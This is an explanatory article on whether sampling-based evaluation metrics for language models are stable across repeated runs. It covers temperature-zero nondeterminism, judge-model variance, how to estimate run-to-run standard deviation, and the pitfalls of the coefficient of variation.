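# Testing whether sampling-based evaluation metrics for language models are stable: repeated runs, coefficient of variation and correlation with human judgments

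## What is a sampling-based metric, and why does its score change between runs?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random, so the same question can get two different answers. A sampling-based metric is an evaluation score computed from one or more of these random outputs. The outputs may come from the model under test or from a second model, called a judge, that grades the first model's work. Either way, the score is partly random, so an evaluator who computes it twice with nothing changed will usually get two slightly different numbers.

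In this invented example, a judge model grades the coherence of three short summaries from 1 to 5. Each summary is an item, so the number of items, N, is 3. A run is one complete pass over the items, and in each run the judge grades every summary twice. Each grade is a sample, so the number of samples per item, K, is 2. An item's score is the average of its two samples, and the run score is the average of the item scores. The evaluator makes two runs, so the number of runs, R, is 2. The last column holds human labels, which are the grades people gave the same summaries.

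| Item | Run 1: samples | Run 1: item score | Run 2: samples | Run 2: item score | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Summary B | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Summary C | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Run score | | 3.0 | | 3.5 | |

The run score rose by half a point although nobody touched the summaries, the prompt or the judge. Summary B actually fell.

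### Three kinds of metric

The simplest sampling-based metric is a success rate. The evaluator gives the model the same item K times and records the share of attempts that succeed, so a coding problem solved in 7 of 10 attempts scores 0.7. The same counting works when no answer is right or wrong. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a model chooses 50 times between a gamble and each of eleven sure amounts. The score is the amount at which the model switches from one option to the other, estimated by fitting a curve to the shares of sure choices.

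A judge's grade averaged over several calls is the kind in the table. The early example is G-Eval. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that a judge asked for one grade nearly always returns a whole number, and often the same one, which leaves many items tied. They wanted a finer score, built from the probability p(s) that the judge gives to each possible grade s:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s p(s)\, s$$

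GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable, so they were estimated by sampling 20 grades per item at temperature 1 and taking the share of each grade. The formula then gives the average of the 20 grades. For example, twelve 3s, five 4s and three 2s give 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.1. In the notation above, K is 20, and a larger K makes each item's score vary less between runs.

Other metrics measure how much the sampled answers agree with one another, regardless of their quality. *S-GRADES* (2026), a benchmark for the automatic grading of student work, takes three predictions per student answer and computes the share that match the most common one. The score is 1 if all three agree, 2/3 if two do, and 1/3 if none do. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version, the total agreement rate, which counts an item only if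 all its repeated answers are identical. Agreement scores are themselves random, so three new predictions for the same student answer can easily score 1 where the first three scored 2/3.

### Run noise, and two ways of repeating

The same basic model fits all of these. Write $X_{ir}$ for the score of item i in run r. Then

$$X_{ir} = \mu_i + e_{ir}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the item's long-run score, the average it would approach over a very large number of runs under the same conditions, and $e_{ir}$ is the run noise, which averages zero by construction. If summary C had a long-run score of 2.0, its noise was −1.0 in the first run and +0.5 in the second. Nobody observes $\mu_i$ directly, and it need not be the right grade either: if a judge always overrates long summaries, the error sits in $\mu_i$ and no amount of repetition will expose it.

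The run score averages N of these noise terms. If they are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the run score has standard deviation σ/√N, so noise that is large in single items can be very small in the average of several hundred. Averaging does not reduce the effect of anything that shifts all the items in a run together.

When a judge model grades another model's text, scores can vary between runs because the tested model writes different text or because the judge grades the same text differently. Grading the same texts again measures only the judge's variation, while generating new texts and grading those measures both sources together. If the two sources are independent, their variances add. For example, standard deviations of 0.4 from generation and 0.3 from judging combine to 0.5, but regrading the same texts would show only the 0.3.

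Many published stability checks re-score fixed outputs. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read images as well as text, reran the scoring three times on identical model outputs. *MultiRef-Compass* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound, sampled 60 examples and repeated the judging pipeline five times on the same videos. The relative standard deviation was below 1% on every metric. These checks measure how consistent the judges are, but not how much the scores would change if the tested models produced new outputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the outputs to isolate the judge, and points out that ordinary benchmark practice regenerates them, which adds more variance.

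*Socio-Foundation* (2026) evaluated one fixed model, built to simulate individual people, five times, generating and scoring new responses each time. One of its benchmarks, LifeChoices, needs no judge because a program checks the chosen option against a reference answer, so all the variation there comes from the model under test. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 80.6% (395 to 403 correct out of 500), with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. On another benchmark, HUMANUAL, a judge model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) grades the responses. The standard deviation for response alignment was about 0.59 points on a 100-point scale, but generation and judging both contribute to it, and five runs of this kind cannot separate their effects.

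Parts of the scoring process other than the judge can also change the score. Three evaluations of Gemini-3.1-Pro in *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gave factuality scores of 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7. The scores probably differ because the checking step searches the web and does not always get the same results.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical results

The *Socio-Foundation* runs all used temperature 0, which ought to have made them identical. Temperature, T, controls how random the draw of each token is. The model gives every candidate token i a raw score $y_i$, and the software converts the raw scores into probabilities:

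$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest raw score, and at 0 the software picks that token. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it always produces the same output for the same prompt.

In practice, results still vary at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Atil and colleagues used these settings to run five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy on some tasks differed by as much as 15% between runs. In a side test, Llama-3-8B gave the same results every time when run on the researchers' own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, which suggests that the variation came from the serving software.

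Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the standard explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order of additions inside the model. As a result, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens differ in their last digits from one request to the next. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

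The laboratory asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the laboratory used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

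More recent measurements confirm that token choices change at near ties, where the model's top two raw scores are almost equal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the token choices of the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In 16-bit arithmetic, 62 of 32,640 choices changed (0.19%), all at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the computation with the same batch size changed none, and in 32-bit arithmetic batching changed none either. *MarginGate* (2026) also reports rare changes at near ties in larger models. These rare changes can still affect many answers, because one different token is enough to change the rest of an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated solutions differed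 somewhere between the two batch sizes.

They also found that the effect of batching depended on text length. With texts of 512 tokens, batching caused no numerical change at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With 384 tokens, more than half of the steps changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, but none changed at 32. A quick test may therefore find perfect determinism only because of the length of its texts.

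Hardware and batch size can also change the score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy under greedy decoding varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, though much less in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper reports that reasoning models are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

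For judge models, the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Ayyagari had four of them re-grade fixed outputs ten times at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform, and measured how often two runs disagreed on the verdict for an item. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), it was between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have hidden some disagreements by returning stored answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini (2024) from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini (2025) only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Temperature 0 is clearly worth using if steadiness is the aim, but not every model allows it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*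 (2026) notes that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests that set it.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two fixes needed for full determinism. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeat, and batch-invariant serving makes the arithmetic repeat. The serving program SGLang supports both, and its seeds also work above temperature 0. Deterministic mode slows it by an average of about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A seeded run is still a single draw, so repeating it gives a standard deviation of exactly zero even though a different seed might well give a different score.

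### Correlation with human labels

Researchers test whether a metric tracks human judgment by correlating its scores with human labels, generally using one of three measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it measures how consistently one set rises with the other, regardless of the amount. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both sets put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

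The choice of correlation coefficient can matter a great deal. In the invented example, both runs rank the summaries A, B, C, while the human labels rank them B, A, C. Spearman is therefore 0.50 and Kendall 0.33 in both runs, but Pearson falls from 0.69 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues found that whole-number grades from GPT-4 had a lower average Spearman correlation with human ratings than the weighted scores (0.502 against 0.514) but a higher Kendall correlation (0.446 against 0.418). They attributed the higher Kendall figure to the many ties.

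A correlation with human judgments also depends on what each point represents. A correlation over items measures whether the texts that people rate highly also get high scores from the metric. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, one that pools all the texts and one that correlates scores across different systems' outputs for each source document and then averages over documents. A correlation over systems averages each system's scores first and then correlates those averages with the human results. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026), on video-generating models, reports system-level Spearman correlations of 0.944 for object permanence, 0.986 for appearance and 0.566 for motion continuity. Each summarises more than 600 human comparisons but is calculated from only 12 points, one per method. The paper notes that such figures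 measure agreement in ranking, not the accuracy of absolute scores.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and the usual check

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies two established terms from metrology, the science of measurement, to language processing. Repeatability is how close results are when the same procedure, operators, measuring system and conditions are used over a short period. Reproducibility is how close they are when some stated condition changes. Belz gives the example of a text classifier with eight published values of one accuracy score, ranging from 0.680 to 0.732 across different teams, computers and code. She recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline, because without it we can't tell how much of such a spread comes from the changed conditions.

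For a sampling-based metric, running the same prompt through the same judge again tests repeatability, while changing the prompt or the judge tests reproducibility. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, measures variation across prompts. Server load doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is a changed condition, but the user can't see or report it, so in practice its effect is counted as noise between runs.

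Papers that defend a metric mostly test repeatability, with three to five runs. The full form of the check has three parts. The run-to-run standard deviation, s, is the square root of a variance computed from the R run scores $x_1, \dots, x_R$ and their mean m:

$$s^2 = \frac{(x_1-m)^2 + (x_2-m)^2 + \dots + (x_R-m)^2}{R-1}$$

The coefficient of variation (CV) divides the standard deviation, s, by the mean, so it can mislead when the mean is small. Computing the metric's correlation with human labels separately for each run shows whether the noise affects how well the metric agrees with people.

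Many papers report only part of this, or a variant. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The reported Spearman correlation was near 0.88 at all three, but it compares the average of the five scores with the level of sycophancy built into the test set, not with human labels. The standard deviation may also be calculated differently from s. *S-GRADES* computes one for each essay over three calls, then averages them across essays. The same calculation on the item scores from the two runs in the invented example gives 0.59, whereas s is 0.35. The usual write-up of that example would be "mean coherence 3.25 ± 0.35 over two runs, CV 10.9%, Spearman correlation with human labels 0.50 in both."

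## How well do a few repeated runs measure the run-to-run standard deviation?

When a write-up gives "± 0.35 over two runs", the 0.35 is an estimate of the true run-to-run standard deviation, $\sigma_{run}$, which is the spread over a very large number of runs. The sample standard deviation s estimates $\sigma_{run}$ from R runs. With three or five runs, s can easily be off by a factor of two. The item scores from the same runs usually give a much better estimate.

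### Five runs over fixed conversations

*Socio-Foundation* reports five runs of MirrorBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model playing the user in a chat writes as a real user would. Each run uses 200 conversations. As a control, the evaluators also scored the human conversations that serve as the reference. On a metric called RNR, the control scored 90.0, 92.0, 90.0, 90.5 and 91.0 out of 100. The human conversations are the same in every run, so this variation comes only from the scoring.

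The mean is 90.7, and the deviations from it are −0.7, 1.3, −0.7, −0.2 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 2.80. Dividing by R − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.70, so s = 0.837.

The divisor is 4 rather than 5 because the deviations are measured from the five runs' own mean. The squared deviations from that mean never add up to more than those from the unknown long-run average, so their sum comes out slightly too small. Dividing by R − 1 corrects for this on average.

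The number after the "±" sign is often the standard error of the mean, s/√R, which here is 0.837/√5 = 0.374. It estimates how far the average of five runs tends to fall from the long-run average, whereas s estimates how far a single run tends to fall from it. As R grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while s settles near $\sigma_{run}$. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical chemists, notes that people are often unsure when to divide by the square root. For a metric, the uncertainty is s for a score from one run and s/√5 for a score averaged over five runs. *Socio-Foundation* states that its error terms are standard deviations. Many write-ups don't specify which quantity they report, and with five runs s is 2.2 times the standard error.

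When R is small, a 95% interval also has to extend more than two standard errors either side of the mean, because s is itself uncertain. Morrison (2020), in *Replicate Error Worksheet*, multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two measurements and by 4.30 for three. For five the multiplier is 2.78, which gives a 95% interval of 89.7 to 91.7 for the control's long-run average.

### How far off s can be

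If the run scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, statisticians know exactly how s scatters around $\sigma_{run}$. Normality is a fair assumption here, since a run score averages many item scores. The quantity $(R-1)s^2/\sigma_{run}^2$ then follows the chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information about the spread. Writing $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ for the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of that distribution, the 95% interval is

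$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{q_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma_{run} \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{q_{0.025}}}$$

For five runs, the two chi-squared values are 11.143 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times s. For the control, it runs from about 0.50 to 2.4 points. Two runs would typically differ by well under a point if the true standard deviation were at the lower end, but differences of three points would be common if it were at the upper end.

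| Runs (R) | Typical error of s | 95% interval for $\sigma_{run}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | 52% | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 36% | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 30 | 13% | 0.80 s to 1.3 s |

The middle column comes from the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), and gives the standard deviation of s as a percentage of its average value. With ten runs, this is still 24%, which the guide calls "surprisingly large".

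The intervals stretch much further upwards than downwards because a few runs can easily land close together by chance. JCGM also notes that s is too low on average. With three runs it averages 11% below $\sigma_{run}$, and there is a 22% chance that it is less than half the true value. With five runs that chance is still 9%. So although authors prefer to report a very small s, one from three runs is weak evidence that a metric is steady.

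Comparing two standard deviations is harder still. When each comes from five independent runs, the larger has to be about 3.1 times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. In *Socio-Foundation*, RNR had an s of 1.723 on the conversations the model generated, about twice the control's 0.837. Five runs therefore cannot establish that the first score is noisier, let alone that the model's changing text is the reason. The paper also warns against subtracting one variance from the other to estimate the text's contribution, since the two scores concern different conversations.

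The standard deviations for LifeChoices accuracy and the two HUMANUAL scores all lie between 0.58 and 0.59, but this is mostly luck, because five-run estimates would ordinarily scatter far more even if the metrics were equally noisy. RNR's standard deviation of 1.723, however, is 4.3 times the 0.396 of GTEval, a judge's grade for how closely the simulated user matches the real one. That gap is large enough to support the paper's conclusion that stability differs between metrics within one benchmark.

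### The spread within each item

A run score omits most of the information in a run. In the invented example of the three summaries, A's rise of 0.5 and B's fall of 0.5 cancelled, so the run score reflected only C's rise of 1.5. With 100 items, many changes cancel, and two run scores can be close even though many item scores changed. Comparing the item scores shows the size of every change.

To use them, let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the run noise in item i. The variances of independent noise terms add, and dividing the sum of the item scores by N divides its variance by N², so

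$$\sigma_{run}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2$$

If every item has the same σ, this reduces to the σ/√N given earlier. The evaluator doesn't know the $\sigma_i^2$ but can estimate each one from that item's R scores, again with R − 1 in the denominator, and put the estimates into the formula. With two runs, an item's sample variance is just half the square of the difference $d_i$ between its two scores, and the estimate becomes

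$$\hat\sigma_{run}^2 = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2$$

In the example, the squared differences are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 2.75. Dividing by 2 × 9 gives 0.153, and the square root is an estimated standard deviation of 0.39. The estimate from the two run scores was 0.35.

The figures happen to be close, but one is based on three differences and the other on only one. For medical measurements, Bland (2011), in *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?*, shows that n subjects measured m times each provide n(m − 1) degrees of freedom. With N items as the subjects and R runs as the measurements, this becomes N(R − 1). Two runs over 100 items therefore provide 100 degrees of freedom, while the two run scores provide 1. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with 1 degree of freedom, and 0.88 to 1.16 times with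 100. For the *Socio-Foundation* control, using the scores of the 200 separate conversations would raise the degrees of freedom from 4 to 800 without any extra runs.

Bland's formula also gives the sample size needed for a given precision. The 95% interval is about ±1.96/√(2N(R − 1)) as a fraction of the estimate, so keeping the error to at most 10% takes about 192 degrees of freedom. Bland's *How can I decide the sample size for a repeatability study?* (2010) gives 11 measurements on each of 20 subjects. Two runs over 192 items would also be enough. (The note prints 386 for two measurements each, but its own formula gives 192.) An evaluator with only one overall score per run would need 193 runs.

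Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, demonstrates the gain with a simulation of 100 items and 5 runs, in which a fair coin toss decides whether each item is right or wrong. Over 10,000 repetitions, estimates of the run score's variance had a variance about 500 times as large when computed from the run scores as when computed from the item scores. Wang uses the result to criticise evaluations that take the standard deviation over runs as their only measure of noise (a practice that also ignores the noise from the choice of items).

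The factor of 500 is a favourable case. Fair coins have sample variances that are unusually steady, and with normally distributed noise the factor would be 100, the number of items. If each item came out right 95% of the time, it would fall to about 15, because the estimate would depend on a few rare failures. The factor also falls when only a small part of the test set is noisy. If 90 of 100 items always get the same score and 10 vary equally, two runs provide 10 useful degrees of freedom. The interval is then about 0.70 to 1.75 times the estimate, so two runs still do roughly as well as eleven run scores would.

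Two mistakes in the calculation can make the estimate too low. One is to divide by R, the default in some software, instead of R − 1. With two runs, this halves every item's variance and makes the final standard deviation 29% too low. Wang points out that a larger N does not help, because averaging over items removes random errors but not an error that every item shares. The other mistake is to average the items' standard deviations, as *S-GRADES* does for its essays, and then divide by √N. *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains, for repeated measurements on several people, that the variances should be averaged instead. In the example, averaging the standard deviations would give 0.34 instead of the correct 0.39, and the gap widens as the items' standard deviations become more unequal.

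The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a run-to-run standard deviation into a number of unstable items. If each verdict in the RNR control is a pass or a fail, a standard deviation of 0.837 points over 200 conversations would arise if about 11 conversations got a coin-flip verdict and the other 189 never changed. The lower end of the interval, 0.50, corresponds to 4 such conversations and the upper end, 2.4, to 93. The upper end is impossible, because 93 coin-flip verdicts would hold the mean at or below 77, and the control's mean is higher than that. This rough calculation therefore rules out part of the interval estimated from the five run scores.

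### When all the items move together

The item-level estimate assumes that the noise in one item is independent of the noise in the others. Wang notes that this holds for the random draws that produce each answer but not for the random seed used to train a model, which affects all the answers at once. Within an evaluation, the assumption fails if the provider changes the judge model it serves between two runs and the new version grades every item a little more harshly. It also fails if the evaluation picks example answers at random once per run and shows the judge the same ones for every item.

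Suppose that each run adds a shift with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ to every item. The true variance of the run score is then

$$\sigma_{run}^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2$$

but the item-level estimate contains, on average, only $\sigma_b^2/N$ in place of $\sigma_b^2$. For example, take 100 items with noise of 10 points each and a shared shift of 1 point. The run score really varies with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the item-level estimate comes out near 1.00. With 10,000 items it comes out near 0.10 when the truth is about 1.00. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise and, if there is a shift, more wrong.

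There is some evidence that served models change over time under fixed settings. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o (a 2024 model) ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift in the 6,930 scores, but regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers save computation when demand is high, but they did not observe this happening. The cycles also fit a daily and weekly rhythm only loosely, since there was no peak at 24 hours and one of the peaks expected on either side of it was at 30.9 hours instead of the predicted 28.0.

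The study's main weakness here is that it used a single problem, so it cannot show whether scores on many items would rise and fall together. Such shared shifts would make the estimate unreliable. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, and found the average results relatively stable, although the service responded faster at the weekend. Five days is too short to rule out small shifts. A shared shift is a real possibility, but there is too little evidence to assume that one is present or large.

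An evaluator can check for a shift that moves the items together by comparing s, the standard deviation across runs, with the item-level estimate. If the items are independent, both estimate the same quantity, and with five runs s will exceed 1.54 times a precise item-level estimate only 5% of the time. A larger ratio suggests such a shift. The check is weak because s is imprecise. A shift as large as the combined item noise doubles the variance of the run score, but five runs would detect it only about 31% of the time.

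Five runs in one afternoon may all fall under the same server conditions, in which case neither estimate includes the shift. For any series of measurements, JCGM recommends asking whether some unmeasured influence drifted during the series, and comparing the average of the first half with that of the second. For a metric that depends on a commercial service, this means spreading the runs over several days and recording when each took place.

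## When is the coefficient of variation informative, and when does it mislead?

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the run-to-run standard deviation s divided by the mean run score m. In the invented example of the three summaries, it was 10.9%. Dividing by the mean removes the unit, so evaluators can compare the spread of different quantities, such as weights in grams and accuracy scores, but it also makes the CV depend on how high the mean is and where zero falls on the scale. For many scores used to evaluate language models, that dependence is strong enough to determine whether a metric looks stable. With few runs, the CV is also about as uncertain as s.

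### Belz's corrected version

Along with the terms repeatability and reproducibility, Belz took the CV from metrology into language processing, as the number that expresses the degree of both. Sets of repeated measurements are usually very small, so Belz adjusts the CV upwards:

$$\text{CV}^* = \left(1+\frac{1}{4R}\right)\text{CV}$$

The factor is 1.125 for two measurements, 1.05 for five and 1.03 for eight.

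The text classifier has eight published F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Belz gives a mean of 0.7036 and a standard deviation of 0.0261, so the CV is 3.7% and CV* is 3.8%. This seems high to her for a score that a program computes.

The ordinary formula for s gives 0.0251 for these eight scores, not 0.0261. The difference is a second correction, which Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, writes out in full:

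$$\text{CV}^* = \left(1+\frac{1}{4R}\right)\frac{s}{c_4(R)\,|m|}$$

Here $c_4(R)$ is the average value of s as a fraction of the true standard deviation, if the measurements follow a normal distribution. It is 0.80 for two measurements, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for five. Both factors largely correct the same downward bias of s in small samples, so applying them together makes the result too large, by about 5% with five runs and 12.5% with two. That is small next to the uncertainty in s, but it matters when comparing papers, because with two runs CV* is 41% larger than the plain CV of the same numbers.

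Belz also suggests isolating the effect of a changed condition by computing the CV with everything fixed, computing it again with the condition varied, and taking the difference. This understates the effect, because independent sources of noise combine by adding their variances, not their standard deviations. If the mean stays the same and the CV rises from 3% to 5%, the changed condition contributes √(5² − 3²) = 4%, but subtraction gives only 2%.

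### What the CV is good for

Belz's other example is a torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings, some about 30 years apart, ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, with a CV* of 2.6%. The largest drop in weight came from a conservation treatment that removed dirt and corrosion. The four most recent weighings had a CV* of only 0.5%. Although grams and F1 scores share no unit, we can still say that the weighings varied less relative to their mean than the classifier's scores did.

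The comparison works because zero means "none" for both quantities, either no mass or no correctly identified cases. Changing the unit is also harmless. As Belz, Popović and Mille (2022) point out in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, the CV stays the same if every score is multiplied by 100 to turn fractions into percentages, because s and m grow by the same factor.

Some measurements of language models, such as answer length, response time and cost, fit this description well. If a model's answers average 400 words with a run-to-run standard deviation of 20, and cost an average of 30 cents with a standard deviation of 3, then the CVs are 5% and 10%, so cost is less steady than length. The CV is most useful when noise grows in proportion to the quantity measured, because one percentage then describes the noise at every level. This may be the case for answer length if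 long answers vary by more words than short ones.

Most quality scores have a maximum as well as a minimum, and their noise does not grow like this. If a model nearly always gets the top grade, its scores cannot vary much.

### Where the scale puts its zero

The coefficient of variation depends on how a rating scale is numbered. In two studies of a program that writes football reports, people rated the clarity of the same texts from 1 to 7, with averages of 5.64 and 6.30. Belz computed a CV* of 10.98% for these averages. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same ratings would have given 13.19%, and the CV* for fluency would have risen from 13.5% to 16.4%. The values rise because renumbering lowers the mean by one without changing the standard deviation.

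Belz therefore shifts every scale to start at 0 before computing CV*. For a scale that starts at 1 and has a mean score of m, the shift multiplies the CV by m/(m − 1), which is 1.2 for a mean of 6, 2 for a mean of 2 and 3 for a mean of 1.5. Reporting the CV of unshifted grades from 1 to 5 thus makes a metric look more stable than it would on the shifted scale, and the effect is largest for the lowest-scoring models. In the invented example, shifting raises the CV from 10.9% to 15.7%, and Belz's two corrections then raise it to 22.2%.

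Shifting makes scales with different starting points comparable, but it doesn't give them a natural zero. The lowest clarity grade does not mean "no clarity", and a text graded 4 is not twice as clear as one graded 2. An evaluator could also rate unclarity instead, with 0 for a perfectly clear text. The football ratings would then average 1.03 with the same standard deviation, and CV* would be about 64%.

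The same two studies asked people to guess which team's supporters each report was written for. They guessed correctly 91% of the time in one study and 96.75% in the other, which gives a CV* of 6.1%. Belz and colleagues conclude from this that the guessing task is more reproducible than the clarity and fluency ratings. But with only two teams, random guessing would be right half the time, so one could reasonably measure accuracy from 50% instead of 0. CV* is then 13.1%, almost exactly the clarity figure. If we count wrong guesses instead (9% and 3.25%), CV* is 94%.

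### Success rates and failure rates

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of its tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The CV is about 1% for its success rate but 20% for its failure rate, because the standard deviation is still 1 point while the mean is only 5%. Similarly, the *Socio-Foundation* control scores, which average 90.7 out of 100, have a CV of 0.9%, but this rises to 9.0% if one measures their distance from 100.

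The general formula follows from the standard deviation of a proportion. If a run makes n independent attempts (N items with K samples each, so n = NK) and each succeeds with probability p, the success rate has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}$$

| Rate p | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 | CV, n = 1,000 | Attempts needed for a CV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
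| 99% | 0.31 points | 0.3% | about 1 |
| 50% | 1.58 points | 3.2% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.95 points | 9.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.31 points | 31% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 points | 100% | 99,900 |

The standard deviation is largest when the rate p is 50% and shrinks towards both ends, while the CV falls steadily as the event becomes more common. For small p, the CV is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events in n attempts. At a rate of 1%, a thousand attempts produce about ten events, so the CV is about 0.32.

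The estimated rate of a rare failure will therefore have a high CV however carefully the evaluator builds the metric. This reflects real uncertainty, because ten events are too few to tell a rate of 1% reliably from one of 1.5%, and for a dangerous failure that difference may matter. The CV misleads when a paper applies one limit to every metric. To meet a limit of 10%, an evaluator would need nearly 10,000 attempts for a failure rate of 1% but almost none for the matching success rate of 99%, although the two rates contain the same information.

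The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. When the runs repeat a fixed set of items and some items are harder than others, the run-to-run CV is lower than the formula predicts. If 10 of 1,000 items fail every time and the other 990 never do, the failure rate is exactly 1% in every run and its CV is zero. So a CV far below the formula's value suggests that the same items keep failing.

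### Scores that can be negative or average near zero

Suppose a judge compares the answers of two models and always picks a winner. Over five runs, the first model's net win rate (its share of wins minus its share of losses) is −0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and −0.01. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0255, so the CV is 255%. The plain win rate, computed from the same verdicts, averages 50.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, for a CV of 2.5%.

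The 255% figure is also unstable. The standard error of the mean is 0.011, slightly more than the mean, so five more runs could easily give an average much closer to zero and a CV of thousands of percent, or a negative average. Taking the absolute value of the mean, as the full formula for CV* does, keeps the CV from being negative but not from being huge. If every run scores exactly zero, as often happens with rare failures, the CV is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

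*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) reports the CVs of several metrics over 11 repeated answers to each medical question. It leaves out BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to score text, because BLEURT can be negative. That is a sensible choice, but it means the CV comparison doesn't show how stable BLEURT is.

### Different quantities under the same name

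The healthcare paper computes a CV for each question and examines the distribution of these CVs. This differs from the CV of a run score, and other papers use the name for yet another quantity. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the first half of 2026 on 36 long engineering and research tasks, with three attempts at each. Its CV for a model is the standard deviation of the three scores on each task, averaged over the tasks and divided by the model's mean score.

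The invented example shows how much these can differ. The run scores have a CV of 10.9%. Dividing the summaries' average standard deviation of 0.59 by the mean, as in AutoLab, gives 18.1%. Computing a CV for each summary and averaging the three gives 26.3%, mostly because summary C has both the largest spread and the lowest mean.

The gap widens with more items because item noise partly cancels in the run score but not in the item-level measure. If the noise is independent between AutoLab's 36 tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation is at least the average task-level standard deviation divided by 6 (√36). The last column of this table shows the result for five of the models.

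| Model | Mean score | Average standard deviation per task | AutoLab's CV | CV of the run score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.099 | 0.13 | 2.1% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.152 | 0.28 | 4.7% |
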